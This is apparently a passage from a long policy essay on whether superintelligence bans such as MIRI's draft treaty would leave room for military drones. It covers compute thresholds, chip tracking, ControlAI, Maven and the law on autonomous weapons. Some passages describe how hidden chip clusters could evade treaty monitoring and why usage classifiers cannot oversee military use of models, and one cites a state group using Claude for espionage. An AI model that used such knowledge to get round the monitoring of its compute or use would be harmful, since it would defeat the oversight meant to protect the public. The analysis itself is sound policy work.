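The draft allows for AI with a specific application. The technical body that runs the agreement could exempt safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and "other activities deemed safe" from the training limits. A separate list of permitted research includes drug discovery, climate modelling and "robotics for specific tasks". Neither list mentions weapons, and no article in the draft sets a rule for drones or autonomous weapons. The drafters discuss armed forces mainly as owners of data centres. They expect militaries to resist monitoring and would allow less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, but inspectors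 would still have to confirm that nobody was training a banned model there.

This silence would matter mainly for large models. The United States and China could each veto an exemption, so neither could count on one for its weapons. Without an exemption, an army training a model with more than 10^22 FLOP would have to disclose its code and training data to the technical body and get approval from its main rival's inspectors. The draft would protect secrets with supervised access and a ban on removing data, but few generals would want Chinese or American officials to learn which targets their drones can recognise. In practice, states would rely on the 10^22 threshold, rather than an exemption, to keep automated weapons.

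### How much computing a drone's software needs

An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If 16 of them average 40 percent of their top speed, they perform 16 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4, or about 6.3 × 10^15 operations a second. At that rate they reach 10^22 FLOP in 18 days and 10^24 in five years. Scher and colleagues get 7.3 days and two years because they assume 50 percent utilisation and lower-precision arithmetic, which the chip does twice as fast. On either estimate, someone with 16 hidden chips could cross the monitoring threshold within weeks but would need years to reach the banned range.

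YOLOv8, a popular family of object detectors, includes versions small enough to run on a drone's onboard computer. The smallest performs about 9 billion operations to analyse one picture, and the largest about 258 billion. Training on a picture takes roughly three times as many operations as analysing it, because the computer must also calculate how to adjust the model. If a developer trained the smallest version on 120,000 labelled pictures and showed it each one 500 times, the training would take 9 × 10^9 × 3 × 120,000 × 500 operations, or about 1.6 × 10^18 operations (FLOP).

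| Training run | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s at 40 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest YOLOv8 detector | 1.6 × 10^18 | 4 minutes |
| Largest YOLOv8 detector | 4.6 × 10^19 | 2 hours |
| Monitoring threshold | 10^22 | 18 days |
| Small language model | 8.4 × 10^22 | 5 months |
| Ban | 10^24 | 5 years |
| DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese general-purpose model | 4 × 10^24 | 20 years |

The smallest detector needs about one six-thousandth of the computing that would trigger monitoring. In practice, training would take longer than the table shows, because small models use large chips inefficiently, but the FLOP total would be the same. An army would have more pictures, but training the largest detector on ten million of them would use about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, which is still under the threshold. These estimates strongly suggest that MIRI's limits would not stop anyone from training the recognition software on today's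 drones.

There is no such margin for drones that can reason in language about what they see. The small language model in the table has 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and is trained on 2 trillion tokens (fragments of words). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so this model falls well inside the monitored range. An army could stay below that range by adapting an older model. Further training a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of military text would take only about 4 × 10^20 FLOP. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, notes that developers can customise general-purpose models for military use. Even if no new general models were trained, developers could therefore keep making new military tools from existing ones for years.

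### Verifying a limit on computing

Inspectors would have trouble controlling models directly, because anyone can copy a file. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, finds that many states are unsure how export controls apply to algorithms, training data and models. MIRI's draft would control chips instead. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors in them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a small number of factories could record new chips and track them to approved data centres.

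Governments would also have to find the chips already in use. One H100 draws 700 watts, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much electricity as a small city, and satellites can detect its power lines and waste heat. Scher and colleagues expect governments to be monitoring every cluster of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the agreement's first day, those above 1,000 by day ten and those above 100 by day 100. Governments would search for smaller clusters by checking sales records, interviewing technicians and rewarding people who hand in chips. The agreement gives states 120 days to declare every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, but according to an appendix, the smallest clusters are expected to take two years.

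Once inspectors knew where the chips were, they would check what the chips were doing. Training a large model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so inspectors could limit those connections. They could also install cameras, measure power use and repeat a sample of the declared work to see whether the results matched. Chips that can report on themselves securely may take two to five years to develop, and until then people would have to be on site.

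A hidden, medium-sized cluster is the most worrying case. Scher and colleagues think 10,000 chips would be fairly easy to find, but are unsure whether 1,000 would be. At 40 percent utilisation, 1,000 H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days. The drafters estimate that smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. One secret run at this scale would be unlikely to produce a superintelligence, because the drafters deliberately set the limit below the level they consider dangerous. The other side could still conclude from it that the agreement had failed.

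The remedy for such suspicions is a challenge inspection, which requires a state to open a site within 24 hours. But the executive council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. An earlier version, If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, avoids this by letting a majority of a 15-member council decide. The MIRI draft relies more on each power's own spies and satellites, and on informants, to whom other states would offer asylum.

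NIPP, an American think tank on defence policy, rejects the whole approach. It argues that states can count and cap weapons but not AI, because AI is a general-purpose capability that depends on a country's industrial base. It also thinks a slowdown would help China, which could catch up while others waited. The drafters would count chips, which is a fair answer to the objection about counting. They accept that the United States would give up its technological lead.

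States would also want to be able to withdraw from an agreement. MIRI's draft requires a year's notice, during which a departing state must give up or disable its large chip clusters. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months, about as long as the fastest data-centre construction has taken so far, so that members could still stay ahead of an outsider that had begun to build. A government worried about defence would find Finke's terms easier to accept, but they would also make it easier to restart the race.

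### ControlAI and the precursors of superintelligence

ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a global ban on superintelligence, relies less on the claim that small models are enough for war. Leahy and Alfour set out its position in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*. They distinguish superintelligence from its "precursors", meaning all the tools, techniques, equipment and resources critical to building it, including existing AI systems and the computing power behind them. They say that these systems and their computing power have played a critical role in the wars in Ukraine and Iran, so a country that gave them up would be weaker militarily.

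Leahy and Alfour therefore favour different rules for superintelligence and its precursors. They think a country should ban superintelligence even if no other country does, because a system that nobody can control threatens the government that permits it. They want limits on precursors to take effect only after enough countries have joined an agreement. They call an American ban on new data centres "unilateral disarmament", and add that companies could get round it by improving their algorithms, using existing data centres or building abroad. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, makes the case for a treaty in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), arguing that no country benefits from AI that could wipe out humanity.

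The distinction between superintelligence and its precursors is clear in principle but harder to apply, because developers make AI more capable by improving precursors, and nobody knows which improvement would produce a superintelligence. A country that bans only superintelligence could come very close to building it without breaking its own law. Because of the same uncertainty, MIRI's plan would stop large training runs well short of the danger MIRI fears, which is why it needs both great powers from the start.

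ControlAI's plan restricts one military use of AI. Under the agreement Leahy and Alfour want, members could impose sanctions, tariffs or trade embargoes on countries that "integrate general purpose AI into command-and-control loops of their military". Command and control is the system through which commanders receive reports and issue orders. The rule would not apply to a drone with terminal guidance. It would probably apply to Agent Network, the Pentagon project that is developing AI agents to help run battles, and perhaps to the Maven system now that it includes Claude. Leahy and Alfour do not specify whether a model that only summarises reports would count. Other countries would also struggle to tell how a military was using a model, since the same model on the same computers can both summarise reports and propose targets.

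A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress on September 23, 2026 combines a ban on superintelligence with the kind of unilateral limit that ControlAI opposes. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Some violations could bring 20 years in prison. Sanders also wants the government to work with other countries on a worldwide ban, according to *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026), but the American pause would not depend on their agreement.

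*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence broadly, including any AI that can match people "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A vehicle detector clearly falls outside that definition, but a general-purpose model used in a headquarters might fall within it. Axios reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's Astra model, released in September 2026, might already qualify as artificial general intelligence. If a court agreed, the law could deprive the armed forces of a tool that the Pentagon's 30-day rule is meant to give them.

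### Research and chips with more than one use

MIRI's draft would restrict research as well as training. Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of AI by a factor of three each year, so a limit on computing alone would soon stop working. The restrictions would cover research into methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, training models across scattered computers, and better design and manufacturing of AI chips. They would still allow an engineer to teach a drone to recognise a new type of vehicle.

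The draft agreement restricts some useful military research. Drones need chips that do more work for less weight and power, but the draft restricts "more efficient AI chips" without an exception for small ones. An army might also want to retrain its models on many small computers near the front, because jamming could cut its link to a data centre. The same methods could help someone train a banned model outside monitored sites. Members would all face the same restrictions, so none would fall behind another, but their drones would improve more slowly than those of an outsider with its own chip industry.

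A military could find the checks on research harder to accept than the limits themselves. The United States and China might place auditors in organisations whose projects are hard to tell apart from restricted research, which could include an American weapons laboratory that works on efficient vision models.

Even the chips on finished drones could fall under the draft's rules. The draft treats chips in one place as a cluster if together they have more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Cheaper versions of the Jetson Orin, the module that investigators found in the wrecks of Russian drones, have 8 gigabytes each. Read literally, the draft would make a depot with more than 160 such drones a covered site, which its owner would have to declare and open to inspection. This is surely unintended, and the draft leaves the exact definition of an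 AI chip to an annex.

An exemption for drone modules would carry only a small risk. A cheap Orin module has roughly a hundredth of an H100's computing capacity, so the modules from a million drones would match about 10,000 H100s. That far exceeds the limit, but anyone who removed them from the drones would have to connect a million slow chips well enough to train one model. A treaty could address the remaining risk by exempting modules only while they are installed in vehicles.

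Members of the agreement would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside it. They would also need permission to sell those countries other chips made with 28-nanometre or more advanced technology, such as the processor in a recent Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer used on some Ukrainian drones. A country at war would therefore find it very hard to stay out.

### When training gets cheaper

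Finke points out that a limit on computing would not pause AI development, because developers would keep improving their data and algorithms. MIRI estimates that these improvements bring a threefold gain each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need 10^22 in a little over four years, and the 16 chips that anyone may keep unmonitored could train it in 18 days instead of five years. Leahy and Alfour give the example of GPT-2, an early language model that may have cost about $43,000 to train. An equivalent now costs about $73, though cheaper hardware accounts for part of the fall.

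The separation between drone software and dangerous AI depends on a gap in training compute, which shrinks as general AI needs less compute. The research restrictions are meant to slow this. If they worked badly, the agreement's technical body would have to lower the thresholds, and narrow military AI would start to lose the protection of being below them. A monitoring threshold that fell by two-thirds every year would reach the training compute of the largest YOLOv8 detector after about five years and that of the smallest after about eight. Detectors would also need less compute over time, so the margin would probably last longer.

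Limits on training also do not restrict capable models that already exist. In their draft, Scher and colleagues judged that AI at the time could do little to speed up the creation of superintelligence. They warned that if a model could automate a large part of AI research, inspectors would have to control how people used it as well as what they trained, which would require more invasive measures. If Brockman is right about Astra, such a model may be close. Inspectors would then need to know what general-purpose models were doing inside every large data centre, including those that serve military headquarters.

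## The case that military power will depend on general AI

Small models may be enough to control a drone but not to run an army. Commanders also have to decide where to send the drones, work out what the enemy is hiding, keep fuel moving and choose which weapons to build next. These jobs vary too much for anyone to train a separate model for each. Some strategists therefore expect a state with more capable general AI to do nearly all of them better, and to defeat a rival that has only narrow AI even if the rival's drones are just as good.

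Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) develop this argument in *AI and International Security*, a paper written for OpenAI, which sells general-purpose models to the Pentagon. They interviewed senior national security figures and left out image recognition and the last stage of targeting because they think general models may change the balance of power more. They compare AI to the marine chronometer, a clock made for merchant ships that allowed navigators to work out their longitude. It also allowed European navies to reach countries that had been safe from them.

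Pruet and colleagues observe that general models tend to get better at mathematics, coding and writing at the same time. If this continues, the first developer to reach an important level of ability in one area will also be the first to do so in many others. An army with narrow AI would have to collect data and train a model for every new task, while a rival with general AI would get the same abilities in a single update.

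### What general ability could add

Pruet and colleagues measure planning by its horizon, the number of successive decisions whose consequences a planner can reliably work out in the time available. A trap is a move that looks good for several steps and turns out badly only later. Suppose an army moves its fuel depots forward to support a fast advance. This helps for the first five decisions, but at the sixth the enemy destroys a bridge and strands the fuel. A staff that can see five decisions ahead will make the move, and an enemy that can see six can lure it into doing so. Seeing a sixth decision ahead would help the staff a great deal here, though seeing a seventh might add nothing. Pruet and colleagues therefore expect extra computing power to bring sudden jumps in what a military can do.

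Uncertainty limits how far ahead a planner can predict. If it predicts each step correctly 90 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets six steps in a row right 53 percent of the time (0.9^6) and seven in a row less than half the time. At 95 percent a step, its chances stay above half for 13 steps, so halving the error rate roughly doubles how far ahead it can predict. But some errors come from facts the enemy hides, and better reasoning about yesterday's photographs may not reveal where a brigade went last night. Better sensors and narrow recognition software would also help to find it.

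General AI might also uncover some secrets by inference. Pruet and colleagues distinguish social secrets, such as what ministers said about a war plan, from technological secrets, which are facts about the physical world. A model might roughly reconstruct the ministers' discussion from information about their behaviour. It could also work out a technological secret independently. Mathematicians outside government did this with public-key cryptography, years after GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had secretly discovered it. Neither method would require a spy to steal the secret, and the other side might never know it had been uncovered.

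Cyber operations provide the clearest evidence so far. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in the NIPP article *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, cite Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that the model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, including one that was 27 years old. They also cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude to carry out 80 to 90 percent of an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, though only about four of the intrusions succeeded. Defenders can use such models to find and repair the same flaws, so the advantage may go to whoever gets the better model first.

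The largest claims concern weapons design. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster, so that by 2040 the field has made as much progress as it would have made in a century at its old pace. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class submarines, which carry nuclear missiles and deter an attack because an enemy cannot find them. In this scenario, before the last submarine began its first patrol, sensing would already be fifty years beyond the level that had been expected for the year that submarine retired.

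### From a small lead to a decisive one

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an earlier and bolder version of the argument in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). Pruet and colleagues cite it among works that examine how rapid progress could turn even a small lead in AI into a decisive advantage. A lead can grow because the leading country uses its better models for research, including research on AI. If its research ran ten times faster during a six-month lead, it would make five years of progress at the old pace.

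Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) accept much of this reasoning in *Superintelligence Strategy* but do not recommend a race to superintelligence. Eric Schmidt's companies supply the Bumblebee drone. The three authors call superintelligence "a way to fast-track all future military innovation" and think a country that alone possessed it might overwhelm others as the conquistadors did the Aztecs. Such a country might find every hidden missile submarine, destroy a rival's infrastructure with cyberattacks, or build missile defences good enough to stop nuclear retaliation.

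They expect rivals to respond to such a project with sabotage, from covert interference with training to air or missile strikes on data centres. They call this threat Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that it could deter any state from trying to dominate the others through AI. To keep this deterrence stable, they want governments to make clear what would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

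Hendrycks and colleagues also urge states to compete by adopting AI-enabled weapons, integrating AI carefully into command and control, and securing a domestic supply of chips. Their strategy therefore supports extensive military automation while threatening anyone who tries to use AI to gain a monopoly on power. It differs from MIRI's proposed treaty mainly in relying on sabotage instead of inspectors, but both require states to know what their rivals are training. A data centre that serves a military headquarters could also be used to train a dangerous model, so a nervous rival might attack it by mistake.

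Pruet and colleagues reason that if the benefits of AI arrive gradually, a state that has fallen behind loses more by attacking than by waiting. If one more advance could bring decisive superiority, waiting may look worse than attacking. The belief that general AI will decide wars can therefore make an attack on data centres more likely, even if the belief is wrong.

Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to develop AI as quickly as possible and deny advanced chips to China, because "the best counter for a sophisticated AI is a better one". (They say Claude largely wrote the part of the article that contains this sentence.) The claim is plausible for cyber operations but less convincing for the front in Ukraine, where a cheap jammer can defeat a drone unless the drone is controlled through a fibre-optic cable.

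### What Maven's figures measure

The main evidence that general models already matter in war comes from the Maven Smart System. Steckler's figures for the system rise from under 100 targets a day to 1,000 and then 5,000. They appear to come from one anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, whom the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson interviewed for her book *Project Maven*. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports the same increases as a tenfold gain from computer vision and a further fivefold gain from language models. GZERO Media (2026), citing Manson, describes the 1,000 and 5,000 figures as targets the system could process.

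Computer vision, not the language model, still finds the targets in the pictures. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the agency, told Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections and look for patterns over time. They can also help analysts interpret what an enemy intends and draft possible responses. Palantir's demonstrations show an analyst typing questions about the battlefield and getting proposed courses of action. A narrow vision model could do none of this, so the fivefold gain, if accurate, supports the argument from general ability.

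Another comparison favours simpler tools. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match a targeting team from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Palantir announced only in November 2024 that it was bringing Claude to classified networks, and CSIS says Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models there. Most of the hundredfold reduction in staff therefore probably came from computer vision and from putting all the data on one map.

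Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said his people used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. If software had done all the collecting, the same staff could have analysed about 33 times as much without any AI. The consolidation is still going on, and the Pentagon's AI chief estimates that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

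Processing a target is also different from striking it. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*, Manson says American forces hit 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war and about 6,000 in the first ten days. After the first day they averaged roughly 550 a day, a ninth of what Maven could supposedly process. Something else probably limited the pace, perhaps aircraft, munitions or the time needed for approval. The difference was larger in Ukraine. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to pass the Ukrainians 70 possible targets on some days in 2022 and never more than 267 in a day.

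Maven has also made mistakes, which a daily total would count the same as correct detections. Kraus reports that more than half of its early detections in Somalia were wrong. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a case in Syria in 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The survivor, a farm labourer named Barakat, said he and two friends were on their way home from an olive press. The attack killed his friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim.

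The count also does not show whether a strike helped to win the war. In Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson notes that the United States had hit more than 12,000 targets in Iran by early April without achieving its stated aims. Jon Bateman, a former Pentagon adviser, compares the enthusiasm for such totals to the body counts of earlier wars. Maven's record is good evidence that general-purpose models help a headquarters work faster, but it does not yet show that they decide wars.

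Kraus reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request nonetheless includes $58.5 billion for AI-enabled command and control, slightly more than for autonomous and remotely operated systems.

### How a data centre can direct a weapon

OpenAI promised the Pentagon that its models would run only in the cloud, but critics say the important decisions may come before a drone loses its link. A model in a data centre could read intelligence reports, choose a fuel depot as a target and assign a drone to attack it. Before take-off, it could send the drone a route and a list of objects to look for. If the drone then lost contact, it could finish the attack with a simple detector. The general model would have selected the target without running on the weapon. This works best against fixed targets, since a plan made an hour ago may be useless against a moving truck.

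Most of the components already exist. In public demonstrations of Maven, a user selects a target that AI has detected, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the attack from the same screen. Software could take over several of these choices. Robert Work, who approved the project as deputy defence secretary, told Manson that drones and other robots have autonomy "on the move", while systems such as Maven that find targets and match them with weapons have autonomy "at rest".

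OpenAI also planned to use classifiers, programs that check how customers use its models. According to Transformer, a person familiar with the Pentagon's negotiations with AI companies told The Verge that classifiers could not confirm whether anyone had reviewed a target before a strike, and that OpenAI could not use them to block an action the government considered legal.

Language models may soon also translate spoken orders into instructions for drones. In early 2026 the Pentagon launched a $100 million prize for drone swarms that can be controlled this way. Manson told Hendrix that OpenAI was supporting two bids and that Anthropic had entered without success.

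The critics have the stronger argument, because a cloud-only rule restricts where a model runs but not which decisions it makes, and human control depends on those decisions. The same point weakens one argument for banning superintelligence while keeping drones, because the small model on a drone is weak evidence of how much general AI the drone's owner needs.

### What today's models can and cannot show

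A state that refused to build superintelligence could still use general AI as well as narrow AI. Claude speeds up work in Maven while falling far short of superintelligence, and MIRI's draft treaty would let armies keep running models they already have. The fivefold gain therefore comes from a kind of AI that a ban could leave in service. The evidence would count against a ban only if it showed that a military needs more capable models than the ban allows.

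Pruet and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI was not yet changing the foundations of national power, either because it was not capable enough or because nobody had found the right way to use it. Mythos Preview appeared two months later, so the first explanation may not hold for long. Finding the right way to use AI could take longer. Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, told Pruet's team that a military unable to absorb AI is like a person sitting at a feast with their jaw wired shut.

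### Factories and tests

Even a superintelligence would have to wait for prototypes to be built and tested. Suppose a new undersea sensor takes ten years to develop and deploy, with four years of analysis and design and six of building prototypes, testing them at sea and manufacturing. If AI makes the analysis and design ten times faster, the project still takes 6.4 years, which is only about 1.6 times as fast. Even if AI makes that stage instantaneous, the project takes six years.

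Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If thinking takes up a share p of a project's time and AI makes it s times faster, the whole project becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. The project could become ten times faster, as in the submarine scenario, only if thinking took up at least 90 percent of the time or AI also sped up the physical work.

American attempts to automate drones at sea show what the physical work involves. The Pentagon trained Maven's software to recognise Chinese ships, using a huge set of images it had collected. Manson told Hendrix that spray on a small boat's camera could make the software lose track of a ship. The companies that built the drones preferred their own vision software, and engineers struggled to install Maven's on many different machines. A more capable AI could help write the software, but people would still have to take the boats out in bad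 weather.

Production is a harder limit, because even an excellent plan for a fleet needs shipyards to build it. As Bateman and Manson discuss, China has far more capacity to build warships than the United States, and the United States cannot catch up. The Pentagon has responded by fitting jet skis with weapons and autonomous software, because American industry already makes jet skis in large numbers.

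These limits constrain some capabilities more than others. Missile defences that could stop a nuclear retaliation would need large numbers of interceptors, and tracking every submarine would need sensors across whole oceans. But a cyberattack needs little manufacturing, and an army can send better software to drones it already owns. A superintelligence might also replace some tests with simulations, improve factories or design weapons that existing factories can make. Physical limits would probably give rivals time to respond to new hardware but offer much less protection against cyberattacks.

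### If both sides stop

Most of these advantages are relative. A planner that sees six decisions ahead can trap one that sees five, but neither has this advantage if both see five. A mutual halt would hold both sides to the same limit.

Dodge and Hochberg think such a halt would bind only the United States, because China would sign an agreement and cheat while American courts made American companies comply. They compare the cheating they expect to Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's record on arms control. They also point to leaks in existing chip controls, including a case in which Singapore charged three men with fraud over the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips.

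Their own policy has a similar weakness, since a government that cannot track chips will also struggle to keep them out of China. But export controls can still slow a rival down when some chips get through, whereas a single hidden project could make a ban on superintelligence fail. The more military power a superintelligence would bring, the more a state could gain by cheating, so anyone who accepts the argument from general ability should want stricter verification than an ordinary arms treaty has.

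### When narrow AI would no longer be enough

A good test of whether armies need general AI would compare two forces with similar weapons, numbers and data, only one of which had a general-purpose model. If that force kept winning, and its opponent could not make up the difference with more drones or newly trained detectors, narrow AI would no longer be enough. The war in Iran is a poor test because the United States had much stronger forces to begin with. Higher target counts would not show that armies need general AI either.

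The useful comparison for a ban on superintelligence is between the best model the ban would allow and a more capable one. Armies could start with exercises where the same staff fights the same campaign using successive generations of models, against opponents who can hide and deceive. If newer models produced better plans but the force still ran out of missiles on the same day, missile production would be the main constraint. If each generation reliably defeated the one before it with the same missiles, a state that stopped improving its models would have good reason to fear a rival that kept improving its own.

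Outside military exercises, the strongest warning would be a country that repeatedly took new weapons from first design to combat in months while its rivals needed years, or a country whose AI could shut down air defences that the previous generation of models had helped to secure.

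## The case for legal limits on autonomous weapons

A state could give up superintelligence and still use drones that choose people to kill. A separate campaign seeks legal limits on the weapons themselves, however simple their software. It includes the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop the laws of war, and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 250 civil society groups, according to the Kroc Institute, an American centre for peace studies. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 130 states, a majority of the world's governments, have backed a legally binding instrument in general terms.

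The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* calls for outlawing the worst autonomous weapons and keeping people in control of the rest. The ICRC counts a weapon as autonomous if, once someone activates it, it attacks whenever its sensors detect something that fits a "target profile", such as the shape or heat of a type of vehicle. The user of such a weapon, of which a landmine is a crude example, therefore does not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where.

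### Judging whom to attack

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military targets from civilian property, a rule called distinction. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Attackers must also take precautions, such as calling off an attack when the target turns out to be civilian.

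The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues in detail that people cannot hand these judgements to a machine. A pilot who attacks one truck has to judge that truck, but someone who activates an autonomous weapon has to judge in advance every strike it might make, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. The ICRC thinks this is possible only if strict limits keep the range of outcomes small.

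People are the hardest targets to judge. A soldier raising his arms to surrender can look to a sensor like one raising a rifle. Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a wish to talk. A civilian who steals weapons from a base remains protected from attack if he plans to sell them for his own profit, but not if he is helping the enemy.

Objects are easier to classify if their purpose stays the same. Tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives by nature. If a bus carries troops in the morning and families in the afternoon, it is a military objective by use, but only during the morning.

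Even a good detector becomes dangerous where civilian vehicles far outnumber military ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that it recognizes 95 percent of military trucks and mistakes 2 percent of civilian trucks for military ones. If half the trucks in an area are military, about one strike in fifty hits a civilian truck. If only one truck in fifty is military, about half the strikes by the same software hit civilian trucks. For this reason, the ICRC's wish to keep autonomous weapons away from civilians altogether makes sense however much recognition improves.

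Proportionality is even harder to automate. A bridge may have great military value on the day an armoured column has to cross it and none the day after, while the number of civilians on it changes by the minute. A person who activates a weapon at noon would have to estimate both for whatever it hits at four o'clock.

The best-known reply comes from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who has argued since the 2000s that machines could eventually obey the law better than soldiers. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire while a target is uncertain. It feels no fear or anger, and it can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. Arkin pointed to a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which about a tenth reported mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. He also designed an "ethical governor",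 a program that would block any attack that broke its programmed rules.

Much of Arkin's case depends on comparing a robot with a frightened soldier on the battlefield. A pilot flying a drone from a dugout can also hold fire without risking their life, so an autonomous drone has a smaller advantage over a remotely flown one. The ICRC answers such claims by pointing to recent wars, where it sees widespread devastation instead of the precision that promoters of new weapons promised. That is evidence of how armies use their weapons, and it doesn't settle whether a machine could ever recognise surrender. But Arkin is talking about future machines, and he has supported a moratorium until they meet the standard. His argument doesn't support using today's software in weapons that attack people, though it is much stronger for weapons that attack missiles and warships.

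Existing law may restrict autonomous weapons least in the situations where armies most want to use them. The ICRC argues that the duty to take precautions may require an attacker to use another weapon if a feasible one would let a person step in before the strike. But when jamming has cut the radio links and the target is out of reach of a fibre-optic drone, there may be no such weapon.

### Who answers for a wrongful killing

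The philosopher Robert Sparrow set out the problem of responsibility in *Killer Robots* in 2007. If a machine picks the wrong target, its programmers may say they could not have foreseen the mistake and its commander may say he did not choose the target, while punishing the machine would be pointless. Criminal law makes it even harder to hold someone responsible, because a war crime generally requires intent or at least awareness of a serious risk. An officer who honestly and reasonably believed that a weapon would attack only tanks has probably not committed a crime if it hits a bus.

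Many governments reply that the commander remains responsible, and the ICRC agrees. In its view, a human always makes the decision to launch an attack, whatever the machine does afterwards. It equates activating a weapon whose effects the user cannot predict with firing blindly, which is already illegal. An officer therefore could not escape blame by saying that nobody understood the software. The officer's state also owes compensation for violations by its forces, even if no court convicts anyone.

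This reply is legally sound but optimistic about practice. Keeping a person in the loop does not guarantee that anyone will answer for a mistake. A human commander ordered the 2019 attack in Syria after Maven's detection, and the US military still rejected the survivor's claim. It can also be clear who is to blame when a weapon is fully autonomous. If the Ukrainian account of the Zaporizhzhia attack is right, people chose to send the drone to a petrol station, and they are responsible for that choice however the drone behaved when it arrived.

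Cases are difficult to prosecute when a lawful order and a tested weapon produce an unlawful death. A specific rule, such as a treaty ban on activating autonomous weapons near civilians, would help because a prosecutor could show that an officer broke it without having to explain what happened inside a neural network.

### Dignity

Some opponents would object even to a machine that never made mistakes. An ICRC expert quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) said that weapons aimed at people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, calls autonomous weapons "morally repugnant". At a briefing covered in The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026), Carolyne Mélanie Régimbal of the UN's disarmament office said that some decisions,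 above all the decision to take a life, "must forever remain with the human being".

One objection is that there is little dignity in any death in war. An artillery crew usually never sees the people it kills, and a shell can't think about them any more than a drone can. If Arkin turned out to be right and machines killed fewer civilians, insisting on a human choice would mean more civilian deaths, and it would be hard to justify those deaths to the families on the grounds that a person had made the decision.

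Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that somebody in the artillery crew's chain of command decided to fire at that place at that time and could have refused. A drone that searches for people removes the chance to refuse to attack a particular victim. Tests of accuracy can't settle how much that matters, because it is a moral question. International law leaves some room for such questions through the Martens Clause, a provision in the Geneva Conventions that preserves the protection of "the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience".

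The dignity argument fits awkwardly with the ICRC's own proposal, which would let autonomous weapons attack tanks with people inside. If being killed by a machine's choice is an indignity, the tank crew suffers it as much as an infantryman does. The principle of distinction better explains why the proposal treats tanks and infantry differently, because a tank is nearly always a lawful target, while a soldier in a field may have just surrendered.

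### Cheap weapons in more hands

Autonomous weapons can also spread beyond the armies that first build them. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) warns that armed groups, criminals and terrorists could acquire or adapt weapons designed to attack people. Police forces might use them too, but human rights law allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. A drone that attacks anyone who matches a profile can hardly meet that test.

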